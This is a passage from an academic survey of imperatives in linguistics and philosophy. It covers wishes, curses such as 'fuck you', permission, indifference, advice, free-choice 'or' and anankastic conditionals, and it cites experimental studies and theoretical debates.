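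If wishes came only from general reasoning about preferences and control, Greek imperatives should allow them too, since Greek speakers can reason the same way. So part of the difference between Greek and English must be conventional. Condoravdi and Lauer cite Greek as support for their view that wishes come from the meaning of the imperative. But their formula doesn't mention the hearer, so a Greek imperative with the same meaning should also allow wishes. Either the Greek imperative has a narrower meaning, or something else in the language prevents it from expressing wishes.

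Jary and Kissine's work suggests a narrower meaning for the imperative. They conjecture that languages differ in how strictly they limit it to things the hearer can control. Greek would then be stricter than English.

The other possibility is that the subjunctive blocks the imperative in these wishes. Oikonomou and colleagues found that the two Greek forms do compete, with the preferred form depending on how soon the action is needed. They asked 84 participants to rate both forms, side by side, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the action was needed immediately, the imperative averaged 4.73 and the subjunctive 2.93. When it could wait, the imperative averaged 3.28 and the subjunctive 4.43. This makes competition in wishes plausible, but the experiment didn't test it because its wishes were only filler items.

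Some other languages have a separate form for wishes but also use the imperative. According to Jary and Kissine, Spanish speakers use the imperative for some good wishes, though they use the subjunctive much more freely. Georgian has a special mood for wishes about third parties, but its speakers still use the imperative to wish the hearer well. Javanese speakers, by contrast, use one set of forms for requests and invitations and another for good wishes.

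The way Greek expresses wishes has changed. Homeric Greek had an optative, a verb form that could express wishes, and Bianconi and Magni (2023) quote an example from the *Iliad*, a wish that a man's comrades die in the dust. But the ancient Greek grammar published by Dickinson College Commentaries also lists wishes among the meanings of the imperative. One of its examples is *khaire*, literally "rejoice", which was also a way to say farewell. A stock greeting is weak evidence that ancient speakers could make up new wishes in the imperative, but it suggests that the modern restriction is not as old as the language.

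English speakers can also wish with sentences such as "If only it would rain" and "May it rain". Linguists call these optatives too, although English has no special verb form for them. Unlike an imperative wish, an "if only" wish can be about something the speaker knows to be false. A farmer looking at an empty rain gauge can say "If only it had rained!", but "Please have rained!" only makes sense before he looks. *Prolegomena to a theory of X-marking* (von Fintel and Iatridou 2023) notes that wishes can carry the same grammatical marking as the conditionals that linguists call counterfactual. In English, for example, "had rained" appears in both the farmer's wish and "If it had rained, the crop would have survived". The hearer's control also matters less to an "if only" wish than to an imperative one. "If only you'd get some work done on the train" is still a wish, though it may also be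 a reproach or a hint.

### Fixed formulas or free invention

A theory of imperatives might not need to explain wishes if speakers simply learn phrases such as "Get well soon" and "Have a nice day" as a list. Nomura reports that Eirlys Davies, in a 1986 book on the English imperative, and Jary and Kissine, in a later book, doubted for this reason how much weight good wishes should have. They have a point, because "Win the lottery" doesn't work as a wish the way "Enjoy the show" does.

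Nomura replies that this is true of only some wishes. "Good wishes", which are mainly for the hearer's benefit, tend to be formulas, but people freely make up new "private wishes", which are mainly for the speaker's benefit. A cat owner who has been out all day can say "Please don't have made a mess!" while opening the front door. Kaufmann's examples include "Please have the keys with you!" and J. K. Rowling's line "Please don't be dead, Ginny!" None of these is a set phrase. Two of Nomura's own examples, both from films, are a prayer for God to turn the speaker into a bird and a plea for the strength to die well. These are weaker evidence, because someone who believes that God is listening and can help is making a request.

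To explain the difference, Nomura compares both kinds of wish with a typical order, which names something the hearer can do and mainly benefits the speaker. A private wish differs only in that the hearer can't bring it about. A good wish differs in that way and also benefits the hearer, and Nomura suggests that these two differences together are why people can use it in fewer situations. Nomura adds in *A Pragmatic Analysis of Wish Imperatives*, a master's thesis on English and Japanese, that people use the imperative for wishes to show how strongly they want something and to keep up good relations with others.

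Nomura describes the 2021 analysis as a starting point for empirical work and gives no counts. The analysis also doesn't explain why speakers accept some good wishes, such as "Have a nice life", and reject others, such as "Win the lottery", since both are equally unlike orders. Van Olmen found only three wishes and curses among 708 British imperatives, which is too few to help.

The examples still suggest that both sides are right, about different cases. When people wish someone well to their face, they mostly choose from a limited set of phrases, which a theory has to treat as partly conventional. They can invent wishes when the hearer is absent or imaginary, or when the outcome is already a fact. The same words may even fail as a wish in one setting and work in another. "Get tenure!" fails as a wish to a colleague's face, but a friend alone at home could probably mutter "Please get tenure!"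 and mean it as a wish.

### Curses that only look like imperatives

"Drop dead" and "Go to hell" are imperatives with ordinary verbs, and "Fuck off and die" joins two imperatives with "and". The linguist James McCawley argued that "Fuck you" isn't an imperative, though it looks like one. His paper, dated 1967, appeared in a 1971 collection under the pseudonym Quang Phuc Dong, of the fictitious South Hanoi Institute of Technology. Grammarphobia's *A lesson in pornolinguistics* (2017) explains his main tests.

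| Test | Ordinary imperative | What goes wrong with "fuck you" |
|---|---|---|
| Object referring to the hearer | "Assert yourself", not "Assert you" | the object is "you", not "yourself" |
| Negation | "Don't close the door" | "Don't fuck you" |
| "Please" | "Please close the door" | "Please fuck you" |
| Adding a threat | "Close the door or I'll take away your teddy-bear" | "Fuck you or I'll take away your teddy-bear" |
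| Joining with "and" | "Wash the dishes and sweep the floor" | "Wash the dishes and fuck you" |

McCawley also noticed that people can add "carefully" or "tomorrow afternoon" to the sexual verb but not to the curse. He knew of no undisputed English verb that never takes an adverb, so he concluded that the "fuck" in the curse isn't a verb. He called it a quasi-verb and grouped it with "to hell with" and "hooray for", which also express a favourable or unfavourable attitude to what the following noun stands for.

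In *fuck them* (2016), a post to a linguists' mailing list, Benjamin Barrett wondered whether such phrases might be wishes like "May it rain today!" But a wish describes something that could come true, and "Fuck these irregular verbs", another of McCawley's examples, does not. "Go jump in a lake" differs from both because it names something the hearer could do.

Paul Portner, who proposed the to-do list theory, accepts that the English curse isn't an imperative. But the tests don't give the same result in every language or for every similar phrase. He notes in *The semantics of profane quasi-verbs* (2026) that "Go fuck yourself" has the reflexive pronoun of a true imperative, and that Spanish speakers say "¡Jódete!", with an imperative verb and a reflexive.

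Portner thinks these curses do more than express an attitude. Friends sometimes say "fuck you" to each other affectionately. If the hearer already knows that the speaker hates him, "Oh I so hate you!" gives him no new information, but "Fuck you!" is still a fresh insult. A speaker who says "Fuck Johnson!" in front of a prim listener can apologise and say that he didn't mean to offend, but the same apology sounds absurd after "Fuck you!" Portner argues that the curse concerns how to treat its target more than how the speaker feels, and that it amounts to a call to deny the target respect and deference.

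## Permission, reluctant consent and indifference

Unlike a wish, permission concerns something the hearer can bring about and usually wants to, so the speaker only has to stop preventing it. Related uses differ in how the speaker feels about the result and whether the hearer has already shown an interest in it.

| Use | Example | Speaker's attitude | What the hearer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | "Okay, go out and play." | no longer objects | go out or stay in |
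| Offer | "Have a cookie." | happy either way | take one or decline |
| Acquiescence | "Sure, open it." | doesn't mind | open the window or leave it shut |
| Reluctant concession | "Go to Paris then, since you want it so much." | would still rather the hearer stayed | go or stay |
| Indifference | "Go left! Go right! I don't care." | prefers neither | take either road |

A host can say "Have a cookie" to a guest who hadn't thought of eating, whereas "Sure, open it" answers a request. A speaker who has lost an argument can use an imperative to concede, like the exasperated parent in one of Kaufmann's examples who says "Well, then go to that damn party". An indifferent passenger can use one to leave the choice of road to the driver, who still has to take one of the roads.

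Some languages mark these differences. German speakers can add *ruhig* (literally "quietly") to an invitation or an acquiescence but, Kaufmann notes, not to a concession. English has no such particle, but some English phrases suit only one kind of imperative. *Force and Choice* points out that "By all means, do what you like" is fine and "By all means, do what I say" is odd. "Will you?" can follow "Do what I say" but not "Do what you like". The wording of a numerical limit also matters, since "Have up to three slices of pizza" gives permission, while "Have at most three slices of pizza" forbids a fourth.

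Giving permission with an imperative differs slightly from saying "I allow you to". A speaker can say, a little stiffly, "I hereby allow you to leave by the back door, and I hereby allow you to leave by the front door". But "OK, leave by the back door, and OK, leave by the front door" sounds wrong. According to Kaufmann, someone who permits with an imperative assumes that the hearer already wants to do the thing and will now do it unless he says otherwise. The speaker can allow the hearer to use both doors, but can't assume that he will leave by both.

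### Why "must" and "want" fit badly

A guest who asks if she can open the window and is told "Sure, open it" doesn't conclude that she must. This is a problem for Kaufmann's view that imperatives contain a hidden "must". Letting context decide whose rules or wishes count doesn't solve it, because the reply is too weak to be any kind of "must".

Advice that gives one option among several raises the same problem. If someone asks how to save money and a friend answers "Cook at home, for example", the friend has named one thing that would help, and others might too. Kaufmann deals with this by splitting "must" into two parts, "can" and "nothing else will do". A traveller can take a taxi if it is one way to catch her plane, and must take one if it is the only way. Adding "for example" removes the second part. This works well for the friend's advice, but the host who says "Sure, open it" uses no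 such phrase, so the theory still needs to explain what removes the second part there.

Concessions are a problem for theories that explain imperatives by what the speaker wants. Condoravdi and Lauer observe that after "OK, go to Paris then since you want it so much!", the speaker can add "But, don't forget, I didn't want you to", but not "But, don't forget, I don't want you to". So the imperative seems to show that the speaker has changed their mind. Yet the speaker may still dislike the idea. Someone who says "OK, go through this door" can add "but I wish you wouldn't", because "wish", unlike "want", can express a desire that the speaker has given up on.

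Condoravdi and Lauer explain this with their ranking of effective preferences. Before giving in, the speaker most prefers that the hearer stay at home. Afterwards, the speaker most prefers that the hearer go, but still has the old desire, ranked lower. Ordinary permission works the same way, except that the speaker need not still dislike what they are permitting. For offers, Condoravdi and Lauer assume an unspoken "if you like", so that "Have a cookie" means roughly "If you want a cookie, I want you to have one". They treat acquiescence like disinterested advice, so a host who doesn't care about the window takes on the guest's preference for opening it.

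Condoravdi and Lauer's account explains the contrast between "didn't want" and "don't want" better than any rival, but it has to use "prefer" in a very thin sense. If a host tells a guest she can open the window, and she changes her mind and leaves it shut, he won't feel that anything has gone against his wishes. Condoravdi and Lauer can reply that his preference depended on hers and lapsed when hers did.

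### Permission as a conflict with an earlier ban

Permission is also a problem for Portner's to-do list, because an ordinary item on the list is something the hearer should do. He answers that people usually give permission for something that was banned. Suppose a parent has told a child not to eat a banana, and later says "Eat a banana". The child's list now contains both "don't eat a banana" and "eat a banana". The child can't follow both, so is free to choose. The idea is elegant because the imperative works just as it does in an order, and the permission comes entirely from what was already on the list.

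But conflicting items don't always give the hearer a choice. In Portner's own example, "Bring beer to the party tomorrow! Actually, bring wine!", the guest should bring wine. To separate this case from the banana example, Portner suggested that speakers mark an imperative as a permission, for instance by tone of voice or by adding "if you want". Von Fintel and Iatridou object that this gives up much of the theory's appeal, which was that it didn't need hidden elements to distinguish one use from another.

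Condoravdi and Lauer also point out that this account of permission depends on inconsistent lists, which Portner had ruled out to explain why contradictory orders clash. And many offers don't follow a ban. For example, nobody had forbidden the guest to have a cookie.

### Starting from "you may"

The linguist Despina Oikonomou argued in 2023 that, contrary to what most theorists assume, permission is the simple case and commands need the extra explanation. On her view, the basic meaning of "Open the window" is that opening the window is one possibility that fits what the speaker wants.

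Her main evidence comes from the word "only". Suppose someone has agreed to paint several tables. If he is now tired and hears "Only paint the round table", the sentence lets him off painting the others. If he is full of energy and about to paint them all, the same sentence forbids him to paint the others.

In Greek, a speaker can move "only the round table" to the front of the sentence, and "only" then applies to everything that follows. When the sentence contains a word for "can" or "need", the results are different:

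- With "can", the sentence means that the round table is the only one he can paint, so he may not paint the others.
- With "need", it means that the round table is the only one he needs to paint, so the others are optional.

Oikonomou reports that moving "only" to the front of a Greek imperative forbids the other tables, just as it does with "can". If the imperative contained a hidden "must", the move should make them optional.

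She checked this with 27 Greek speakers, who rated sentences for naturalness from 0 to 100. Imperatives with "only" at the front averaged 82.37 when the situation called for a ban and 56.69 when it called for letting the hearer off. The gap was wider when she added a word meaning "at least", which makes clear that the speaker is letting the hearer off. One such sentence scored 44.03 with "only" at the front and 87.48 with "only" in its usual place. The Hungarian and Serbian speakers she consulted reported the same pattern, but two Bulgarian speakers did not.

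The Greek word for "even" supports the same conclusion. A committed left-winger who thinks that some local elections don't matter can use an imperative to tell a friend to vote "even" for the right-wing party Nea Dimokratia, meaning that she wouldn't mind. "Even" implies that the imperative's meaning also holds for some other party. This makes sense if the imperative means "you can vote for them", because several parties can be acceptable, but not if it means "you must vote for them", because the friend has only one vote.

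Oikonomou then has to explain why "Open the window" so often sounds like a command. She treats the command as an implicature, which a hearer could reach as follows:

1. The imperative presents opening the window as compatible with what the speaker wants.
2. A speaker who says "You can open the window" usually implies that the hearer doesn't have to, because she could have said "must". The imperative contains no word that she could have replaced with "must", so nothing blocks a stronger reading.
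3. If the request comes out of the blue, the obvious alternative to opening the window is not opening it.
4. The hearer takes the speaker to be ruling that alternative out.
5. If leaving the window shut is incompatible with what the speaker wants, the hearer has to open it.

Logicians write ◇ for "it is possible that" and □ for "it is necessary that". If p stands for the hearer opening the window, the imperative contributes ◇p and the implicature adds ¬◇¬p (it is not possible that the hearer doesn't open it), which is equivalent to □p.

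The implicature depends on which alternatives are being considered, and Greek speakers can signal this by stress. When the main stress falls on the last word, the whole action is contrasted with not doing it, and the hearer understands a command. When it falls on the verb, the conversation is already about whether to open the window, and the speaker settles the matter in favour of opening it. Oikonomou played recordings to 23 people and asked whether each imperative expressed a possibility or a requirement. They chose possibility, the permission reading, 71% of the time when the stress was on the verb, and requirement 68% of the time when it was on the last word. Stress therefore affects the interpretation, but listeners went against it in roughly three cases out of ten.

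In her account, "may" is the imperative's default meaning, not a fixed part of it. When Greek speakers add *oposdipote*, "definitely", the imperative can only express a requirement, and when they add *kalitera*, "better", it compares two courses of action. She concludes that the form itself only limits attention to possibilities that fit the speaker's desires. An adverb can set the strength, and without one, the imperative means "at least one of these possibilities".

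Francis (2019) makes a related case for English in *Imperatives as weak modals*. A professor who is ending an exam can't naturally say "Put down your pens. Close your exam papers, even!" The same words sound fine if the professor has just announced that the exam no longer counts, because they then tell the students what they are free to do. If imperatives contained a hidden "must", the order should sound fine too, since "You even have to close your exam papers" is fine as part of an order. On Francis's account, "even" requires some alternative to hold as well, but the inference that turns a permission into an order rules the alternatives out, so "even" sounds wrong in an order but not in a permission.

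### Replies from the stronger theories

Kaufmann's theory is closer to Oikonomou's than it looks, because both build commands from "can" and "nothing else". Kaufmann makes "nothing else" a normal part of the imperative that some contexts remove, while Oikonomou has hearers infer it in some contexts. A defender of Kaufmann could say that permission contexts remove it, but would have to explain why they do so even when the sentence has no word like "for example".

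The evidence from "any" is less clear than the evidence from "only". Oikonomou and Francis note that people can say "Pick any flower" or "You may pick any flower", but that "You must pick any flower" sounds odd. Kaufmann replies that "Pick any flower" means that the hearer must pick a flower and that the speaker doesn't care which. Oikonomou answers with the example of a mother whose son is sulking because he couldn't pick the lilies in a botanical garden. When they reach his aunt's garden, the mother can say "Pick any flower" without requiring him to pick one.

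*Force and Choice* disputes the starting point. "You must discard any rotten apples" is good English, and so is the order "Discard any rotten apples". Orders and permissions differ in how much "any" covers. A child who hears "Eat anything on your plate" as an order has to clear the plate, but a guest who hears "Eat anything in the fridge" needn't empty the fridge, and may not even have permission to. The paper concludes that imperatives are ambiguous, with one hidden element for orders and another for permissions. Oikonomou objects that an ambiguous imperative should allow both readings when "only" is at the front in Greek. The middling score of 56.69 could mean that some speakers do get both, which would weaken her objection.

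Kaufmann's example of the two doors is a problem for Oikonomou. If "leave by the back door" only presented one acceptable possibility, adding "and leave by the front door" should be as harmless as giving two explicit permissions. Oikonomou needs a further principle to explain why it isn't, such as Kaufmann's suggestion that the speaker expects the hearer to act. She has good evidence that Greek imperatives involve something like "can". She gives fewer examples for English, and even for Greek the rating study was a small pilot.

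### Indifference as a list

Von Fintel and Iatridou gave indifference uses, such as "Go left! Go right! I don't care", as one of their reasons for leaving the speaker's endorsement out of the imperative's meaning. The driver can't go both ways, yet the speaker doesn't seem to have changed her mind.

Condoravdi and colleagues reply that the passenger uttered only one imperative. They write an ordinary imperative as IMP(p), where IMP is the imperative's meaning and p is its content. A sequence of imperatives can be two separate acts, IMP(p) and IMP(q), or a single act applied to a list, IMP([p, q]).

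People can read a list with no conjunction as joined by "and" or by "or". In "To make this dish, I need beans, corn, tomatoes", the cook needs all of them. In "I need water, tea, coffee", followed by a remark that any liquid would work, one is enough. A driver told "Go left! Go right!" can't do both, so he has to read the list as joined by "or", and the speaker favours going left or right without preferring either. In "Call your mom! Don't call your mom! I don't care!", the speaker favours something trivial, because the hearer has to either call or not call. The hearer therefore asks why anyone would bother to say it, and concludes that the speaker has no preference.

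The same idea covers advice such as "Go right! Go left! You'll get there either way", where the speaker may care a good deal about whether the hearer arrives. It also covers statements. Someone who says "He betrayed us. He didn't betray us. Who knows" is listing two possibilities and showing that he can't tell which is true, so he hasn't contradicted himself.

If indifference depends on hearing a list, pronouncing an imperative like an item in a list should make indifference easier to hear. The researchers tested this with 280 native speakers of American English recruited online, after publishing their predictions and planned analysis. Two men and two women recorded 12 imperatives, including requests, offers and advice such as "Open the window!", "Have a cookie!" and "Turn left!" They recorded each one with an ordinary falling tune and with a list tune, in which the voice rises and then stays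 high.

Each listener heard six of the imperatives, three in each tune, and chose the more likely of two written continuations. After "Turn left!", the choices were:

- **Endorsement:** "Don't go straight. There's heavy traffic there."
- **Indifference:** "Don't turn left! You'll get there either way."

Listeners chose the indifferent continuation significantly more often after the list tune (β = 1.39, SE = 0.15, z = 9.01, p < 0.001). If the model used the usual coding, the list tune made the odds of choosing indifference about four times as high. Listeners still preferred endorsement after both tunes. The researchers think that those who chose endorsement after the list tune expected a list joined by "and". A few listeners also chose indifference after the falling tune, so the list tune helps people to hear indifference but isn't essential.

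Both continuations began with a second imperative, so the result can't be due only to listeners expecting the speaker to go on. It also fits the view that imperatives normally express endorsement and express indifference only in special cases. Condoravdi and colleagues think the result is a problem for weak theories. Von Fintel and Iatridou's default of strong endorsement doesn't predict a link with lists, because a list tune doesn't normally weaken what someone says.

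The experiment doesn't show that listeners treat the sequence as a single imperative. A supporter of Oikonomou could say that the speaker is listing things the hearer may do, and that people naturally use a list tune for a list of options. Both explanations predict the same result. Still, the experiment gives some support to the strong theories' account of indifference uses, so those uses no longer count decisively against the theories.

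### "Or" and the hearer's choice

The list theory also has to explain why saying "or" aloud makes a difference. "Leave or stay overnight! It's up to you" sounds considerate, while "Leave! Stay overnight! I don't care" sounds cold. Condoravdi and colleagues suggest that "or" makes the speaker's preference depend on the hearer's. The considerate speaker favours whichever option the hearer prefers, but the cold one has expressed only a trivial preference.

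When "Take an apple or a pear" is used to give permission, the hearer may take either fruit. Linguists call this effect free choice. It is surprising because a statement with "or" can be true even when only one of the options is available. If Anna took an apple, it is true that she took an apple or a pear, even if there were no pears. Logicians accept that any statement p entails "p or q".

In 1941 the philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that the inference from "P" to "P or Q", which is valid for statements, fails for imperatives. "Post this letter" does not entail "Post this letter or burn it". This became known as Ross's paradox. It is a paradox because anyone who posts the letter complies with both imperatives, so if the meaning of an imperative were just what counts as complying with it, the second should follow from the first.

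*A logical account of free choice imperatives*, by Aloni and Ciardelli, gives an example from Frank Veltman. One doctor tells a patient "Drink milk or apple juice" and another says "Don't drink milk". The patient could comply with both by drinking apple juice, but most people would say the doctors disagree.

Aloni and Ciardelli propose that an imperative describes a set of options, each of which is a complete way for the hearer to behave. A set of options fits an imperative if it meets two conditions:

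1. Every option in the set complies with the imperative.
2. For each way of complying that the imperative names, the set contains an option in which the hearer complies in that way and not in the others.

A set in which the hearer posts the letter in every option fits "Post this letter" but not "Post this letter or burn it", which also requires an option in which the hearer burns it. The first imperative therefore doesn't entail the second. The doctors disagree because the first doctor's imperative requires an option with milk and the second doctor's excludes every such option. The theory also preserves the seemingly valid inference from "Do not post or burn this letter" to "Do not post this letter". The only way to comply with the ban is to do neither, so it doesn't offer a choice.

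Others think that hearers infer the choice by reasoning about the speaker. In *A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission*, Schulz (2005) studies the parallel effect in sentences such as "You may take an apple or a pear". She derives it by assuming that the speaker follows Grice's maxims and knows what the rules allow. A speaker who knew that pears were not allowed would have mentioned only apples.

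Kaufmann denies that imperatives with "or" always let the hearer choose. If a manager tells an assistant, "Send it by post or by courier, whichever the client asked for", the assistant has to find out which one the client asked for. This is easier to explain if free choice is an implicature, because the last few words can cancel it. A theory that makes free choice part of the meaning, as Aloni and Ciardelli propose, needs a further account of how those words change the set of options.

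Permission can also limit how much the hearer may take. A child who hears "Take an apple or a pear" may choose either, but probably shouldn't take both. Barker (2010) argues that a theory of permission has to account for the amount as well as the kind, and uses a logic in which permission works like a resource that the hearer can use up. A child with permission to take one piece of fruit uses it up by taking the apple, and so may not take the pear as well.

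## Advice, recipes and goal-relative instructions

Someone giving directions explains how to get somewhere, rather than agreeing not to prevent an action, as in giving permission. A passer-by in Palo Alto who tells a stranger "Take the train that leaves from over there in 10 minutes" has no stake in the journey, so the stranger's only reason to take the train is that he wants to go.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished commands from advice, which he called "counsel". Someone who commands, he wrote, expects the hearer to act only because the speaker wills it, while someone who advises argues from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes concluded that people can have a duty to obey a command but not to follow advice, because anyone who ignores good advice hurts only himself. He thought people confused the two because they use the imperative for both. He also suspected that advisers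 who press their advice hard are serving their own interests.

A doctor who says "Take these pills for a week" is giving counsel by Hobbes's test, which depends on whose benefit the speaker argues from. Condoravdi and Lauer count the same sentence as a directive because their test is whether the speaker wants the result, and the doctor also wants the patient to recover. The passer-by is clearly an adviser on both tests.

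Recipes and manuals are advice to people the writer has never met. A cookbook writer can write "Whisk the eggs" without adding "if you want to make an omelette", because the recipe's title states the goal. Someone who reads the recipe without cooking it isn't disobeying anyone.

Readers often have to fill in a goal like this. Sæbø's *Anankastic conditionals* gives the example of an announcement that an event is free but "you must be 21, so bring your ID". Readers understand that they must be 21 to attend. In another of his examples, a writer says that tax fraud takes some work because "you have to do really bad things", such as keeping two sets of books. The writer isn't advising anyone to do this, but "Keep two sets of books" would have sounded like advice. So an imperative seems to involve the speaker in the goal in a way that "have to" does not.

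That involvement need not amount to approval. Immanuel Kant called instructions that depend on a goal hypothetical imperatives, and said that for the technical kind it doesn't matter whether the goal is sensible or good. In his example, a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are equally good as instructions if both work.

### How the hearer's goal becomes the speaker's

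Condoravdi and Lauer hold that an imperative commits the speaker to an effective preference, so they need to find one for the passer-by. They propose that people are cooperative by default: if you truly don't care whether something happens, and you know that someone else wants it, you act as though you want it too. In Palo Alto, this works as follows:

1. The stranger asks how to get to San Francisco, which makes his goal a topic of the conversation.
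2. The passer-by doesn't care either way, so he adds the stranger's goal to his own effective preferences. He puts it at the very bottom, where it outranks nothing.
3. If he has no preference that conflicts with the goal, nothing outranks it either. It therefore counts among his top items.
4. By saying "Take the train", he commits himself to preferring that the stranger take it.
5. The stranger looks for a reason for this preference, and concludes that the train goes to San Francisco.

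The preference that the passer-by borrows from the stranger is very weak. He hasn't promised to do everything he can to get the stranger to San Francisco, and he certainly needn't travel there too, because he would rather not go without a reason of his own.

A speaker can tell the stranger who asks how to get into a building, "Officially, you are not allowed to but just go through this door." This sounds fine because he can report someone else's ban without objecting to her going in, which leaves him free to adopt her goal. If he says that he doesn't want her to go in, the imperative no longer fits, because his own preference outranks the goal he would be adopting.

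Condoravdi and Lauer also predict a difference between advice and reluctant consent. A speaker who gives in after an argument still wants the hearer not to do it and can add "I wish you wouldn't", but a disinterested adviser should have no such desire. It does sound wrong to answer the San Francisco question with "Take the train" and then add that trains are dangerous and you wish the stranger wouldn't take one.

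If a speaker giving advice takes on the hearer's goal, "Take the bus" and "I want you to take the bus" should both be good answers to "How do I get to New York?" Kaufmann and Kaufmann (2021), in *Iffy Endorsements*, point out that only the first is. Condoravdi and Lauer therefore have to assume that "want" can't report preferences that people borrow in this way.

Kaufmann and Kaufmann don't need a borrowed preference, because in their theory an imperative contains a hidden "must" whose ranking can come from the hearer's goals. They rule out "but I don't want you to" by requiring that nobody in the conversation have an effective preference against what those goals might call for. Both theories therefore exclude an adviser who would rather the hearer didn't follow the advice, but they differ on whether the adviser also needs a faint preference for the hearer to follow it.

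### The Harlem sentence

Speakers can also state the goal, as in "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train". Linguists call such sentences anankastic conditionals, from the Greek for "necessity". In 1985, Sæbø first identified the problem they raise, and later adapted this example from the words of Duke Ellington's signature tune, "Take the A Train".

The sentence means roughly that the hearer can't get to Harlem without taking the A train. The puzzle is why this paraphrase doesn't mention wanting. Sæbø illustrates this with "The zebra has to outrun the lion if it wants to survive", which amounts to "The zebra won't survive if it doesn't outrun the lion". Nothing in the second sentence corresponds to "wants", but removing "wants to" from the first gives "The zebra has to outrun the lion if it survives", which means something else.

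An ordinary "if" clause narrows down the situations to consider. To check "If you have any US income this year, you must declare it", we take the situations in which the hearer has US income, rank them by how well they comply with the law, and see whether he declares the income in all the best ones. Applied to the Harlem sentence, the method would be:

1. Take the situations in which the relevant facts hold, such as where the trains go, and in which the hearer wants to go to Harlem.
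2. Rank them by how well they satisfy the goals he actually has.
3. See whether he takes the A train in all the best ones.

Von Fintel and Iatridou devised a case in which this fails. You see a lost-looking man on a subway platform and guess that he is trying to get to Harlem. You tell him that if he wants to go to Harlem, he has to take the A train. In fact he wants to go to Hoboken, which only the PATH train serves. What you told him is still true. But step 2 ranks the situations by his actual goals, so the best ones are those in which he reaches Hoboken on the PATH train, and the analysis wrongly predicts that the sentence is false.

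Sæbø's first solution was to add "you go to Harlem" to the ranking goals. This isn't enough here, because the man's goals now include both Harlem and Hoboken, and he can't reach both. He takes the A train to Harlem in some of the best situations and the PATH train to Hoboken in others, so he still doesn't take the A train in all of them. The change also makes "If you want to go to Harlem, you can take the PATH train" true, since he takes that train in some of the best situations.

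People sometimes don't want to do what their goal requires. Sæbø mentions the rich man in the Gospels, whom Jesus tells to sell all he owns if he wants to inherit eternal life. The man wants eternal life but also wants to keep his property. His reluctance doesn't make the advice false, but the advice would come out false if we evaluated it against both goals together.

### Three repairs

The first repair adds unspoken words. Von Stechow, Krasikova and Penka argue in *Anankastic Conditionals Again* that listeners mentally supply a second "to go to Harlem" after "you have to". They analyse this hidden phrase with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. We take the situations where the hearer goes to Harlem, pick those most like the actual one, and check whether he takes the A train in all of them. His desires play no part in this, so the Hoboken problem doesn't arise. The spoken "if" clause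 only confirms that going to Harlem is somebody's goal.

They acknowledge that the role of "want" remains "somewhat mysterious". They also acknowledge that their analysis treats "For kangaroos to have no tails, they have to topple over" like Lewis's "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", although the first is absurd and the second is true.

Von Fintel and Iatridou also suggest a hidden "to go to Harlem", but they treat it as a designated goal that overrides the hearer's other goals. With "have to", the hearer must take the A train in every situation in which he reaches Harlem. With "ought to", his other goals can decide between routes. The linguist Janneke Huitink tested this with a case in which the A train and the B train both go to Harlem, and the hearer would love to kiss the footballer Ruud van Nistelrooy, who is on the A train. On von Fintel and Iatridou's account, the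 hearer doesn't have to take the A train to get to Harlem, but he ought to. Huitink objected to the "ought to" result because the B train would get him there just as well.

Condoravdi and Lauer (2016) argue in *Anankastic conditionals are just conditionals* that hidden purpose phrases can't solve the puzzle, because it also arises in sentences where such phrases make no sense. A speaker can reasonably tell someone who wants to buy a fancy dress to buy a well-made one, but "To buy a fancy dress, you should buy a well-made one" is odd. A speaker can also say that anyone who wants to go to Disneyworld "must spend at least five days there". The five days are not a means of getting to Disneyworld, and the speaker may be trying to dissuade someone who has only three days off.

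Their own solution starts from two senses of the word "want". If someone asks whether you want to play tennis, you can answer "I want to, but I have to teach" or "No, I have to teach", and the answers don't contradict each other. In the first, "want" reports a desire. In the second, it concerns an effective preference, which is what you prefer once you have taken your job into account. The philosopher R. M. Hare had noticed a similar difference. "If you want sugar in your soup" can continue with "you should ask the waiter" or "you should get tested for diabetes", and only the diabetes version is about having a desire.

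If "want" means an effective preference in the Harlem sentence, the conflict disappears. A person's effective preferences have to be compatible as far as he knows, so to suppose that the man is set on Harlem is already to suppose that he is not set on Hoboken. Condoravdi and Lauer then check the sentence in this way:

1. Take the typical situations, among those the speaker considers possible, in which the hearer has an effective preference for going to Harlem.
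2. For each one, look at how events could unfold from there, and rank the outcomes by the effective preferences he has *in that situation*.
3. The sentence is true if he takes the A train in all the best outcomes.

The important change is in step 2, and other conditionals need it too. "If jaywalking is illegal here, this dude has to pay a fine" can be true in a town where jaywalking is legal, because we judge the jaywalker by the law we are supposing, not the actual one. The repair also keeps goals that don't conflict with the one in the "if" clause. For example, someone may have to get a vaccine "if she wants to travel there" only because she also wants to stay healthy.

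A further point in its favour is that a speaker who has just said that John wants to go to Hoboken and not Harlem can't continue "But if he wants to go to Harlem today, he has to take the A train" and has to switch to "if he wanted to". People make the same switch for any condition they know to be false, so it makes sense here if wanting one destination rules out wanting the other.

But people can be wrong about which of their goals are compatible. Phillips-Brown, in *Anankastic conditionals are still a mystery*, objects that Condoravdi and Lauer's solution isn't general, because it only rules out wanting things that conflict with one's *beliefs*. If the man on the platform wrongly thinks he has time for both Harlem and Hoboken, he can have an effective preference for each, and the original problem returns. Sæbø finds no consensus in the literature but sees researchers converging on the two-step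 structure. That structure has the best independent support of the proposals here, while the special reading of "want" solves the problem only for people who know which of their goals are compatible.

### Imperatives with "if"

Speakers can attach an "if" clause to an imperative as well, and the hearer may have to act before knowing whether the condition holds. Charlow, in *Restricting and Embedding Imperatives*, uses a case from the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Rising water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. The rescuers can block one shaft. If they choose the right one, everybody lives, and if they choose the wrong one, everybody dies. If they block neither, one miner dies. Three pieces of advice seem sound:

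- "If they're in A, block A!"
- "If they're in B, block B!"
- "Don't block either shaft!"

Suppose the first instruction only told the rescuers not to leave A open with the miners inside, and the second did the same for B. The rescuers could then follow all three only if the miners were in neither shaft, which is impossible. Charlow traces to Portner the idea that each instruction takes effect once its condition is true. This doesn't help, because one of the first two conditions is true, so the rescuers would have to block a shaft and also leave both open.

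Charlow answers that a conditional imperative adds to the hearer's plans for what to do given certain information. The first piece of advice is about what to do if the rescuers learn that the miners are in A. Until they learn where the miners are, only the third applies. Some people, as Charlow acknowledges, dispute that the three pieces of advice are consistent, but most would probably follow them without sensing a contradiction.

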